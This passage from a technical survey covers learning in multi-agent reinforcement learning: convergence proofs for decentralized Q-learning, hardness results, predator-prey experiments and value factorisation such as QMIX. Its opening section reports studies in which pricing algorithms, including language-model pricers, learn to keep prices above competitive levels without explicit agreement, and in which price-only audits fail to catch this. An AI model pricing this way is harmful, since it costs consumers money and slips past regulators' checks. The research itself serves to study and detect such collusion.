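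The figure for 100 prices is less certain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that with that many prices, sellers' prices fell to 24% of the way to the monopoly level, which corresponds to a profit gain of only about 37%. They fixed training at two million rounds, while Calvano and colleagues trained until the policies stopped changing.

Rivals may also use different algorithms. In Asker and colleagues' basic market, prices stayed high only if both sellers used asynchronous updating. If either seller updated synchronously, the market became competitive. Switching to synchronous updating lowers both sellers' profits, so neither has much reason to correct its outdated values. In a team game, by contrast, agents that evaluate their actions more accurately tend to help the whole team.

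*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that high prices can also arise without reinforcement learning, when much simpler systems estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the price that looks most profitable.

Evidence from real markets is suggestive but rarely identifies the cause. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose when both companies in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That fits coordination between algorithms, but companies seldom disclose how their software works. According to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), 27% of companies that supply repricing software say their algorithms are self-learning.

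Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with language models. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which pricing algorithms based on language models set prices above the competitive level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* examines markets in which sellers use different language models, with the same demand model as Calvano and colleagues. A language model may have learned about pricing and collusion from its training text, so its high prices may have different causes from those of a Q-learner that starts with no knowledge of the market.

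Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, which these agents never make. The Canadian and British competition authorities published papers on algorithmic collusion in 2018, before the main experiments appeared. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) called for policy changes to address collusion that algorithms learn without human involvement or even knowledge. Authorities could demand a company's algorithm and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human cartel. The dispute over punishment affects what they should test for, since a test for retaliation would miss high prices that come from outdated values. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes simulations in which an audit based on prices alone passed sellers with high prices, because it did not know their true costs and the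 prices would have been competitive for sellers with higher costs.

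## What can be proved about convergence in team and general-sum games

Some of the pricing agents stopped changing their prices even though either could have earned more by undercutting the other. They had converged in one sense but not in another, so a claim of convergence has to specify what settles and where. Roughly from weakest to strongest, it can mean that:

- the agents' Q-values settle at fixed numbers
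- the agents stop changing their policies
- their policies form an equilibrium
- their policies form the best joint policy.

In the climbing game, two learners that both keep choosing the middle action have reached an equilibrium worth 7, but the best joint policy is worth 11. Distributed Q-learning reaches the best joint policy, but this is guaranteed only in deterministic team games. The proofs for zero-sum games are about convergence to equilibria, and some apply only to an average of past play.

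Researchers have proved little about ordinary independent Q-learning. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, describe an earlier proof that two Boltzmann Q-learners converge in team games with a single state. They note that Q-learners can oscillate persistently in other games, and they saw little prospect of a convergence proof for the broader class they wanted to cover. They therefore changed the algorithm so that the single-agent convergence proof would apply.

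### Exploration phases

Arslan and Yüksel's method divides time into long exploration phases. During each phase, every agent runs ordinary Q-learning while following a fixed baseline policy, except that it acts at random with a small probability ρ. Because the baselines are fixed, each agent faces an unchanging environment, and its Q-values approach the correct values for its partners' current behaviour.

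At the end of the phase, each agent does the following:

1. It finds its near-best replies, the policies that in every state choose an action whose Q-value is within a small tolerance δ of the highest.
2. If its baseline is one of them, it keeps the baseline.
3. If not, it still keeps the baseline with probability λ, the inertia. Otherwise it switches to one of the near-best replies at random.

An agent needs to see only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and doesn't have to know that other agents exist. However, learning runs in successive phases, which all agents must start and end together. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) studies a version without this requirement.

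The two robots at the doors show why inertia matters. Meeting at the north door pays 10 and meeting at the south door pays 6. Suppose A's baseline is north and B's is south. During the phase, A learns that south is better and B learns that north is better. Without inertia, both would switch and miss each other again, and they could go on swapping doors forever.

With λ = 0.5, there is a 25% chance that only A switches, so they meet at the south door, and a 25% chance that only B switches, so they meet at the north door. Otherwise they are still at different doors and try again after the next phase. The chance that they have not met after ten phases is below 0.1%. Once they meet, neither has a better reply, so both keep their policies.

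### Weakly acyclic games

Arslan and Yüksel extended this argument to weakly acyclic games, a large class. They consider deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. An agent makes a strict best reply when it switches to its best policy against the others' current policies and the switch improves its return from at least one state. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every combination of deterministic policies, some sequence of strict best replies by one agent at a time leads to an equilibrium. Other sequences may cycle, as long as some sequence of strict best replies leads from each cycle to an equilibrium.

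Every team game is weakly acyclic. Each strict best reply raises the agents' shared return, and this cannot continue forever because the number of deterministic policies is finite. In the climbing game, for example, if both agents start at low, A switches to middle, then B does the same, and they reach an equilibrium. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic because it has no equilibrium in deterministic policies.

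Suppose an equilibrium is never more than L switches away. In any L phases, with probability at least p > 0, the right agents switch in the right order while inertia keeps the others in place. The probability of failing in n successive blocks of L phases is therefore at most (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The agents can still go wrong if their Q-values are inaccurate at the end of a phase, but longer phases make this less likely.

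Arslan and Yüksel prove that if all phases are long enough, the probability that the agents' baselines form an equilibrium eventually stays above any chosen level below 1. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the baselines converge to an equilibrium with probability 1. Both results allow for several states and random transitions, but they require that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other.

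The agents must also explore rarely enough that their random moves don't change which reply is best. In the climbing game, for example, if B's partner plays middle but acts at random on more than about 8% of its moves, middle is no longer B's best reply.

The theorem doesn't give explicit phase lengths. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) analyses the method when the amount of experience is finite. Arslan and Yüksel themselves tested the effect of phase length in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 2 and the other −1. The state showed, with 70% reliability, whether both had cooperated in the previous round. The agents updated their policies 1,000 times from each of 16 starting points:

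| Steps per phase | Share of phases at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% |

This game has two equilibria. In one, the players cooperate whenever the state indicates that both cooperated before, and in the other they always defect. The table counts both as successes, so it doesn't show how often the players learned to cooperate.

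### From an equilibrium to the best one

The robots at different doors were equally likely to settle at either door, although the reward is 10 at one and 6 at the other. The result is worse in the climbing game. Calculating from the update rule, agents have a one-in-three chance of reaching 11 if they start with random actions, always identify their best replies correctly and have λ = 0.5. Otherwise they end at 7. An agent that learns the best reply to its partner's current policy does not find out what reward they could get if both changed.

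*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, by Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, includes a two-action game in which the loss from settling on the worse equilibrium can be arbitrarily large. In one instance, both agents receive −100 if they both choose the first action, 100 if they both choose the second and −101 if they differ. Choosing the first action together is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone loses 1, but each agent receives 200 less per round than in the best outcome.

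Yongacoglu and colleagues keep the exploration phases but add an aspiration level, which each agent sets from its own recent results. At the end of a phase, the agent scores its policy by adding up the Q-values of the policy's actions, one for each state. It then compares this score with its best score over a limited number of recent phases, with a small tolerance.

An agent that meets its aspiration switches to a completely random policy with a very small probability γ (not the discount factor here), and an agent that falls short switches with a much larger probability κ. The team therefore leaves poor policies quickly and rarely leaves good ones. In the climbing game, a payoff of 7 falls short of the aspiration of agents that have recently earned 11, so they start searching again even though no agent can improve on 7 alone.

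Unlike Distributed Q-learning, this method can cope with random payoffs because the agents average over a whole phase. In the partly random climbing game, two agents that play middle throughout a long phase estimate its value at about 7, not 14. They may still overestimate a policy by chance and set an aspiration they cannot meet, so they remember only recent scores and the unrealistic score eventually drops out.

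With suitable settings, the long-run probability of using the best joint policy can be as close to 1 as the designer wants. The agents never settle permanently, because even satisfied ones sometimes explore. A variant with fixed aspirations converges with probability 1, but only if each agent's aspiration lies between the best result and the second best. In the climbing game, the designer would have to know to set it between 7 and 11.

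The guarantee depends on a random search over whole policies, which becomes very slow in larger tasks. For an idealised version in which the agents can tell when they have reached the best joint policy, Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the long-run share of phases spent there is at least

1 − Σγ / (Σγ + Π(κ/m))

where the sum and the product run over the agents, and m is the number of deterministic policies available to each. In the climbing game, with κ = 1 and γ = 0.001 for both agents, the bound is 98%. But two agents with two actions in each of ten states have 1,024 policies each. To raise the bound to 99%, their values of γ would have to add up to less than about one in 100 million. The agents might do better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

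Yongacoglu and colleagues tested four versions on a small team game with two agents, two states and two actions. The game had one best joint policy and three inferior equilibria. With phases of 5,000 to 10,000 steps, the agents used the best joint policy in 24–65% of phases at γ = 0.05 and in 91–98% at γ = 0.001. All of these results assume that every agent sees the full state, so they don't cover robots that see only part of their surroundings.

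### Taking turns

Agents can also avoid simultaneous changes by learning one at a time. Arslan and Yüksel describe a process in which only one agent switches to a strict best reply at each step. It needs no inertia, but the agents must agree in advance on how to decide whose turn it is.

MA2QL (multi-agent alternate Q-learning), which Su and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies this idea to teams. One agent updates its Q-values while the others keep their policies fixed, then the next agent takes its turn. The joint policy converges to an equilibrium if each agent learns its values accurately enough during its turn. An accurate best reply cannot lower the team's return, so the return keeps rising until no agent can raise it alone.

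The order of turns can determine which equilibrium the team reaches. Suppose A starts at high and B at low in the climbing game. If A learns first, it switches to middle, B follows, and they stay at a payoff of 7. If B learns first, it switches to high, and they reach 11. Taking turns also slows learning in large teams, because only one agent improves its policy at a time.

### Learning as if teammates will respond well

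Two methods by Jiang and Lu aim for the best joint policy while all agents learn at once. In I2Q, from 2022, each agent learns as if its teammates always respond to its action in the best possible way. Suppose two robots, A and B, must push a boulder together. When A pushes, the boulder moves only some of the time, depending on B. A learns the value of moving from one state to another, and then values pushing by the best next state that can follow it. This best next state doesn't depend on what B is currently doing, so A's learning problem stays the same while B changes.

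The guarantee covers deterministic tasks. If chance also affected the boulder, the best next state might be due to luck, and A would make the same mistake as an optimistic learner that once received 14 for middle.

Best possible Q-learning, from 2023, is designed to handle random transitions. An agent averages over the random outcomes for each way its teammates could behave, then takes the highest of these averages. This rule, applied to the payoffs of the partly random climbing game, gives middle a value of 7 and high a value of 11, so both agents choose correctly.

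To calculate these averages, an agent needs batches of experience during which its teammates' policies stay fixed, and together the batches must include the teammates' best responses. Each batch must also be long enough to give a reliable average. If two agents played middle together for only five rounds per batch, their average would exceed 11 in 19% of batches, and an agent that kept the highest average would overvalue middle. The guarantee also requires a single best joint policy or some rule for breaking ties, because agents that have learned the correct values must still select the same equilibrium.

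### No general guarantee for hysteretic Q-learning

Nobody appears to have proved a general convergence result for hysteretic Q-learning when several agents learn at once. Yongacoglu and colleagues list the algorithm among methods with only empirical support. The guarantee for Distributed Q-learning covers only full optimism with a learning rate of 1, not the ratios between 0 and 1 that hysteretic learners normally use.

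An example rules out a guarantee that covers all noisy team games. Suppose one agent's choice alone determines the team's reward. Action X gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and action Y always gives 6. By the fixed-point equation, a hysteretic learner with a ratio of 0.1 values X at 9.1, so it chooses X, although Y has the higher average reward. Its values have converged, but its policy is not even an equilibrium. For any fixed ratio below 1, some constant reward for Y slightly above 5 produces the same mistake. A guarantee for deterministic team games remains possible, and the success rates near 100% in the ordinary climbing game are consistent with one.

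### Coarse correlated equilibrium

General-sum games are harder because agents may disagree about which outcome is best. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) cites a 2003 result by Hart and Mas-Colell that uncoupled learning rules, in which agents adapt without using the others' payoffs, have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium. Theorists therefore often aim for a weaker condition, a coarse correlated equilibrium.

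A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions. A mediator draws a joint action from it and tells each player its part, and no player can gain on average by opting out. A player that opts out must commit to one action before the draw, while the others still follow the mediator. In the door example, the mediator could toss a coin to choose a door and send both robots there, so that each earns 8 on average. A robot that opted out would average 5 by always going north and 3 by always going south, so neither would opt out.

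Players can reach such an equilibrium without a mediator by keeping their regret low. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the same choices by the others. In the first six rounds of matching pennies, B won three times and lost three times. If it had always shown heads, it would have won four times and lost twice, so its regret was 2. If every player's average regret shrinks to zero, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Efficient learning rules achieve this in games with a single state, even when the players act independently. This is weaker than convergence of play, because the players' current policies may keep changing.

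### Why several states make this hard

In a game with several states, a player that had followed a different policy would also have visited different states. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, asked whether players could still keep their regret low if they all ran the same efficient algorithm independently. The paper measured regret against every alternative policy, including those that react to past events.

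Their answer is negative in three settings:

- With two players whose policies depend only on the current state and step, no algorithm can guarantee low regret in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. This assumes that PPAD, a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, has no polynomial-time solution.
- With three players, the same holds even if their policies can use the whole history, under a slightly stronger assumption that also covers randomised algorithms.
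- If the players don't know the game, the number of episodes they need grows exponentially with the number of players. This result needs no assumption about computational hardness.

The same limits apply to a central computer that controls all the players and, in the first two cases, knows the whole game. The proof starts from any two-player matrix game and builds a Markov game around it. If players choose their policies independently in each episode and have low regret, their play forms a fairly short list of joint policies, none of which uses shared randomness. Foster and colleagues show how to convert any such list into an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original matrix game. A fast learning algorithm would therefore compute Nash equilibria quickly, which most experts believe is impossible.

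Shared randomness removes this obstacle. Foster and colleagues describe V-learning, in which agents learn independently and then use common random numbers to choose the same point in their learning history. The method efficiently finds a coarse correlated equilibrium that the agents can play together.

These results concern general-sum games and don't imply that every team game is hard. When a team knows the game and sees the whole state, a central planner can treat the team as a single agent and find the best joint policy by standard methods. If the agents keep playing that policy, none of them has any regret.

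#### Discounted games

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, study games in which later rewards count for less. They cite a result by Daskalakis and colleagues that computing a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if its policies must use the same rule at every step. Yorulmaz and colleagues instead allow the rules to vary from step to step.

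For any fixed discount factor, independent learners have no polynomial-time method of reaching an error that shrinks like one over a power of the game's size. The proof assumes the "exponential time hypothesis for PPAD", which states that a standard problem in the complexity class PPAD takes exponential time to solve.

Another algorithm has a guarantee for any general-sum game, apparently the first for agents that share no information or randomness. The agents use a policy-based method called optimistic mirror descent and adjust their policies more slowly at early steps of an episode than at later ones. In a game with two steps and 10,000 episodes, the learning rate is about 50 times smaller for the first step than for the second. Early actions determine which states the agents reach later, so changing the early policies slowly keeps the later learning problems fairly stable.

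For episodes of H steps, the error bound shrinks in proportion to T^(−3/(3H+1)), where T is the number of episodes. Halving this bound takes about 2.5 times as many episodes if H = 1, 40 times as many if H = 5 and 1,290 times as many if H = 10. In a discounted game, the agents can ignore rewards far enough in the future. The number of episodes needed is then "sub-exponential", which here means that it grows faster than any fixed power of the desired accuracy but more slowly than an exponential.

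The number of episodes needed can still be enormous. With costs between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a target error of 0.1, the method has to cover 51 steps. For episodes of that length, halving the bound takes nearly three quadrillion times as many episodes.

The basic version also assumes that every agent learns its exact Q-values after each episode. In a more realistic version, agents see only the states and their own actions and costs, and they estimate their Q-values by holding their policies fixed for blocks of episodes, much as Arslan and Yüksel's agents do. It also requires that the agents reach every state often enough.

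### Separate states and one-bit signals

Learning can be much faster if the players cannot change one another's states. In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, Etesami (2026) studies games in which each player's next state depends only on its own state and action, although its reward may depend on the states and actions of all players. Wireless devices that share a channel are one example. Each player sees only its own state, action and reward.

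In these games, the long-run share of time a player spends in each state depends only on its own policy. Etesami uses this to turn the game into a simpler one in which each player directly chooses how often to take each action in each state. The players don't know which frequencies are possible, so they estimate this from their own moves while they learn.

Average regret shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/2), where T is now the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The time needed depends on the size of each player's own state space, not on the number of joint states. Ten players with 20 states each have about 10 trillion joint states, but each player needs to explore only its own 20. The result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium for any reward function. Etesami also proves convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but only under an extra stability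 condition on the rewards.

Kiremitci and colleagues aim for the equilibrium that is best for the group, and allow a small amount of communication. The agents try random joint policies, keeping each one for a long phase. At the end of a phase, each agent sends a single bit, "content" or "discontent". It signals discontent whenever it could gain more than a set amount by changing its policy alone. Otherwise it signals content with a probability that rises with its own return.

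In the door example, with no tolerance for a worse reply, the rule could work as follows. If the robots meet at the north door, each signals that it is content with probability 1. If they meet at the south door, each does so with probability 0.5^(10 − 6), or 1/16, so both do so with probability 1/256. If they miss each other, both signal discontent, because either could gain by switching. In a random search, both robots therefore signal that they are content 256 times as often at the north door as at the south door. They count how often this happens for each policy, then commit to the one with the highest count.

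The method also works in general-sum games, where the designer decides how to combine the agents' returns into a measure of welfare. Total regret, measured against the best equilibrium, grows logarithmically with time, apart from a term caused by the random actions within each phase. The proof assumes that one equilibrium in deterministic policies is clearly better than the others.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results, which concern how the required time grows with the size of the game. Kiremitci and colleagues' agents search at random through all deterministic policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states. An agent with two actions has 1,024 policies in a game with ten states and more than a million in one with twenty.

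## Hunters and prey: does learning joint values help?

In a team game whose state is fully visible, central Q-learning has a convergence guarantee that independent learners lack. But the guarantee assumes that the team keeps trying every joint action in every state indefinitely, and real training runs are much too short for that. Researchers have often used hunting games to test which approach works better in practice. In these games, two hunters may catch their prey by working together or by chasing it separately.

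### What Tan's hunters gained by sharing

Tan had hunters chase randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter ran ordinary Q-learning and saw only the closest prey within a limited distance. When one hunter could catch prey alone, independent hunters learned to do much better than hunters that moved at random. Tan then let pairs of hunters share information in several ways.

Sharing what they saw helped hunters only if they could see far enough. Short-sighted hunters learned more slowly when they shared, because a hunter could not stay near a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. Hunters could also share what they had learned, either by using a single table of values or by periodically averaging their two tables. A hunter that caught a prey could instead send its partner a record of the whole chase, which the partner replayed to update its own table. All three methods made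 learning faster, but the hunters ended up no better than independent ones.

The methods required different amounts of communication. Hunters that average their tables must send all their values each time, so communication increases with the size of the table and the frequency of the exchange. A hunter can also learn from the chase records of another hunter with a different range of vision, as long as it can interpret them. The hunters learned fastest from the records of an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey.

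Sharing made a lasting difference when two hunters had to be on or next to a prey to catch it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters tended to head straight for whichever prey they saw, and failed when they chose different ones. Hunters that could see where their partner was learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to learn about, but soon overtook the independent ones. Hunters that also shared their views of the prey started even more slowly and finished best. The advantage remained when there was only one prey. Tan suspected that the hunters had learned to herd it, but found their movements hard to analyse.

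Each of Tan's hunters learned values only for its own actions, and they improved on the joint task because they saw more of the situation. The experiments therefore don't show whether hunters with the same information would do better by learning the values of joint actions.

### Two predators against two prey

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether learning joint values helps. Two predators chase two prey on a grid of 5 × 5 or 8 × 8 squares with a few obstacles. All four agents move at the same time, and a predator catches a prey by ending up on its square. A caught prey stays in play, and the episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. Either both sides are equally fast, or the predators or the prey can move two squares at a time. Each of these three conditions is run with unlimited stamina and with stamina that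 runs down as the agents move, which makes six settings.

Every agent sees the positions of all four, which gives about 280,000 possible arrangements on the small grid and 11.3 million on the large one. An independent learner stores five values for each arrangement, one per action. A central learner stores 25 for its team of two, or about 283 million values on the large grid.

Predators gain 100 for a capture and lose 5 per step, and a captured prey loses 100. Because captures are rare early on, Atif and colleagues also gave predators a small bonus for getting closer to the nearest prey, and gave prey a small bonus for getting further from the nearest predator. They trained the agents for 200,000 episodes, with ten random seeds for each main condition. They tested all four pairings of independent and central predators with independent and central prey.

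Atif and colleagues' standard central learners choose actions differently from the textbook version. Each team learns one table of joint values from its summed rewards, but each agent then chooses separately, by averaging the table over all its partner's possible actions. Joint-action learners average in a similar way, but they weight the partner's actions by how often they have seen them. This averaging is why they can miss the best outcome of the climbing game even with a correct table. Atif and colleagues also tested a textbook version, in which both predators carry out the best joint action in the table.

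#### Central learners did worse in both roles

Central predators took up to 18.2 steps longer than independent ones to make their two captures, and central prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps than independent prey. Atif and colleagues made 24 comparisons between the methods on each grid, and the difference was statistically significant in 22 on the small grid and all 24 on the large one.

Hunt times are harder to interpret when both teams use the same method. Central learning made both teams worse, but worse predators lengthen a hunt and worse prey shorten it, so the result depends on which effect is larger. On the small grid, all-central hunts took longer than all-independent ones when predators and prey were equally fast, but less time when the predators were faster. A reader who saw only these matchups could wrongly conclude that central learning helps fast predators.

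Sharing the reward caused part of the problem. An agent that learns from the team's total reward cannot easily tell how much it contributed. When both teams used the same method at equal speed on the small grid, the shared reward lengthened hunts by 3.3 steps, and the joint table added another 4.3. In a smaller test with three seeds, more training widened the gap, which roughly doubled after a million episodes. But without the bonuses for distance, the gap shrank to at most 1.4 steps at equal speed on both grids.

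#### When acting on the joint value helped

On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, central predators' average hunt fell from 40.8 steps to 23.7 when they carried out the best joint action instead of averaging over their partner's actions. Hunts were shorter with all ten seeds. In the other small-grid settings the change helped little or not at all, and in one it made hunts 5.7 steps longer. On the large grid, it made hunts 6–15% longer in every setting.

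A likely reason is that the predators had tried so few of the joint actions. All values start at zero, and most rewards are negative. Suppose an independent predator moves from three squares away from the prey to two. It loses 5 for the step and gets a bonus of 1.2, so with the study's learning rate of 0.25, the value of this sensible move falls from 0 to −0.95. Every untried move still has a value of 0, so it now looks better.

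Untried joint actions look better for the same reason, and there are many more of them. On the small grid, predators using the best joint action in their table had never tried it in that state on 14–27% of their visits. On the large grid the figure was 80–94%, so using the "best" joint action there mostly meant trying something new. Atif and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They cite a 2025 comparison in which a central controller found better solutions than independent learners when it had plenty of experience, but lost this advantage in larger settings.

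### A tie-breaking rule that changed the winner

Untried actions also tie with one another, so a learner needs a rule for choosing among them. In the usual implementation, independent learners take the first of the tied actions in the list, while central learners pick one at random. Atif and colleagues tested the effect of this detail by running the independent learners both ways. The table shows how many steps longer hunts took on the large grid when both teams were central than when both were independent:

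| Setting | Independent learners take the first tied action | Both methods break ties at random |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | +5.5 | −5.6 |
| Equal speed, limited stamina | +6.4 | −10.9 |
| Faster predators | +8.4 | +0.4 |
| Faster predators, limited stamina | +6.2 | −5.8 |
| Faster prey | +0.2 | −6.2 |
| Faster prey, limited stamina | +13.4 | −4.6 |

Independent learners had clearly shorter hunts in five settings under the usual tie-breaking rules, but when both methods broke ties at random, central learners had clearly shorter hunts in five. The first action in the list is a move to the right, so agents that take it by default tend to drift in the same direction. Most of the effect came from the prey. On the small grid, where the agents had tried most of the actions they rated best, the tie-breaking rule changed hunt length by at most two steps.

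Comparing trained agents with random ones, the usual check on training, would not have revealed the problem. Trained agents beat random ones in every setting on both grids, although on the large grid trained predators caught random prey only 1.14 to 1.45 times as fast as random predators did. Atif and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how often agents choose actions they have never tried, and use the same tie-breaking rule for every method. The main comparison, in which central learners did worse in both roles, used random tie-breaking throughout.

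### Did the predators hunt together?

Two predators can catch prey quickly without coordinating if each is a good hunter. Atif and colleagues therefore replayed the trained agents with learning switched off, applied two tests, and counted a pair as coordinated only if it passed both.

One test was whether the trained predators gained from hunting with each other. Suppose two random predators make 2 captures per 100 steps, and replacing either one with a trained predator raises this to 5. Each trained predator then adds 3, so a trained pair would make 8 if its members gained nothing from hunting together. If the pair makes 10, the extra 2 are the gain from cooperating.

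The other test compared the predators with random predators facing the same prey, to see whether they more often arrived at it together or approached it from opposite sides. On the small grid, trained predators arrived together more often in 20 of 24 combinations of methods and settings. But they mostly came from the same side, and the pair gained from hunting together in only two combinations. Both involved independent predators, and the gain disappeared when the agents stopped making random moves. No pair coordinated on the large grid.

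Central predators did not coordinate more than independent ones in any comparison. Even those that cut the hunt to 23.7 steps did not meet the full definition of coordination. They gained from hunting together, but they arrived at the prey together no more often than random predators.

Atif and colleagues had also planned to measure how much one predator's move revealed about the other's. This measure was misleading because it rose when both predators drifted to the right by default, and more generally when both reacted to the same situation.

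*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* found that seemingly elaborate joint hunts can arise from fairly simple decisions. In the new study, the researchers wrote down their predictions before measuring coordination. One was that predators would cooperate more when they were slower than the prey, as earlier work on hunting had suggested. Instead, predators arrived together least often when the prey were faster.

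The main limitation of the new results is that one predator could catch a prey alone, so they are weak evidence about tasks that no agent can do alone. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would behave much as the trained ones did. Atif and colleagues built a version that needs two predators per capture but did not run it. In the 2007 pursuit test of hysteretic learning, where a capture needed both predators, central Q-learners outperformed ordinary independent ones.

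### Splitting the team's value among its members

With neural networks, a team can estimate the values of joint actions without storing a separate entry for each one. It still has to find the best joint action, and each agent has to carry out its part using only its own observations. Centralised training with decentralised execution often meets both requirements through value factorisation, in which the training algorithm learns a value for the whole team that is built from one value per agent.

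Value decomposition networks (VDN), introduced in 2017, simply add the agents' values:

Q_team = Q_1(own observations, own action) + … + Q_n(own observations, own action)

During training, the algorithm compares the sum of the agents' values with the team's reward plus the discounted value of the next step, and adjusts all the agents' networks to reduce the difference. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest value. This maximises the sum, so the agents can choose the joint action with the highest estimated value without communicating.

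#### What a sum cannot represent

With this simplification, no choice of individual values can reproduce the climbing game. In any table built from sums, the values of high-high and middle-middle must add up to the same total as those of high-middle and middle-high, but the actual totals are 11 + 7 = 18 and −30 − 30 = −60.

If all nine joint actions are equally common in the training data, the closest sums, measured by squared error, are as follows. (These and the later figures for the climbing game are calculations from its payoffs, not experimental results.)

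| | B plays high | B plays middle | B plays low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays high** | −9.2 | −10.6 | 0.8 |
| **A plays middle** | −8.6 | −9.9 | 1.4 |
| **A plays low** | −1.2 | −2.6 | 8.8 |

The best joint action is worth 11 but is estimated at −9.2. Playing low together is worth 5 but is estimated at 8.8, so both agents choose low. They rank their actions exactly as independent learners do against a random partner, even though training covered every joint action.

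#### A more flexible combination

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a less restrictive method, QMIX. It replaces the sum with a "mixing" network that can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways. The only restriction is that raising one agent's value must never lower the team's value:

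∂Q_team / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX uses a mixing network to combine the agents' individual values into a joint value. The network's weights cannot be negative, so raising an agent's individual value never lowers the joint value. The agents' individual best actions therefore form the best joint action according to the network. Further networks set these weights from the full state of the world, so the same individual values can combine differently in different situations. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network or the full state.

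For example, suppose two agents receive 0 if both choose X, 1 if only one chooses Y and 8 if both choose Y. A sum of the agents' individual values cannot represent these payoffs, because 0 + 8 does not equal 1 + 1. QMIX can represent them, because Y is the better choice for each agent whatever the other does.

QMIX must rank A's actions in the same order whatever B does. The climbing game breaks this rule because A should prefer high to middle when B plays high, but middle to high when B plays middle. If all joint actions are equally common, the closest table that obeys the rule gives 4.25 for both playing high and 5 for both playing low. The estimate for high is much better than VDN's, but the agents still choose low. Rashid and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that this restriction can keep QMIX from learning the best policy, and that more random exploration makes the problem worse.

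QTRAN, a method from 2019, learns an unrestricted joint value alongside a simpler sum that the agents can act on. In principle it can represent many more games than QMIX, but according to Rashid and colleagues it is hard to train and performs poorly on complex tasks.

Another approach is to learn joint values only for agents that affect each other directly. A coordination graph links these agents and splits the team's reward into terms that each involve only a few of them. The designer usually has to know in advance which agents to link, and the agents have to exchange information to find the best joint action.

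Despite its restriction, QMIX learned faster and performed better than independent Q-learning, VDN and COMA on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. COMA is a centrally trained method that adjusts policies directly. QMIX's advantage was largest in the harder battles and those with several types of unit. Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX needed both the full state and a flexible mixing network to do well consistently.

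### Independent learning returns

In "Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?" (2020), Schroeder de Witt and colleagues challenged the case for central training on the same StarCraft battles. Their agents learned independently using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Each agent's policy therefore changes gradually, which may also make learning easier for its teammates. Atif and colleagues cite the paper among several studies in which independent learners with neural networks were often competitive.

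Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, found that how well independent learners compare with centrally trained methods depends on the task. In one task, each of two agents had to reach a landmark that only its partner could identify. Independent Q-learners did poorly without memory but matched the centrally trained methods with a recurrent network. In the video game *Space Invaders*, where two players can do well without coordinating, independent Q-learners scored well, but a centrally trained version of PPO scored higher.

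In *Pong*, independent Q-learners came a close second to a method that models its opponent and beat the centrally trained methods. In a chase with three predators and one faster prey, independent agents learned to act well individually but did not learn to cooperate. In most of these tests, the agents trained a single network on their pooled experience, so the independent learners were less separate than robots that each have to learn from their own experience.

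### No overall winner in 2026

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) compared nine methods in a task where agents spread out over a map to complete jobs. If several agents choose the same job, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. Fully central Q-learning was feasible only in the three smallest of the task's nine versions. The number of joint actions rises from 729 with three agents and six jobs to 759,375 with five agents and 12 jobs. A central method that broke the joint action into parts could handle every version.

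Independent Q-learning usually trailed the best method by a few per cent. With five agents and 12 jobs, it scored 488, compared with 507 for centrally trained PPO. With 100 jobs on a much larger map, it scored 6,106, and the differences between methods were too small to rank them. MAA2C, another centrally trained method, scored 6,090 there, but the independent Q-learning agents clashed by choosing the same job about six times as often as MAA2C's agents did. With so many jobs available, losing an occasional turn hardly affected the score.

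Independent and centrally trained PPO have identical results and margins of error in seven of the nine versions. Separate training runs would rarely match exactly, so these figures are of little use for comparing the two methods.

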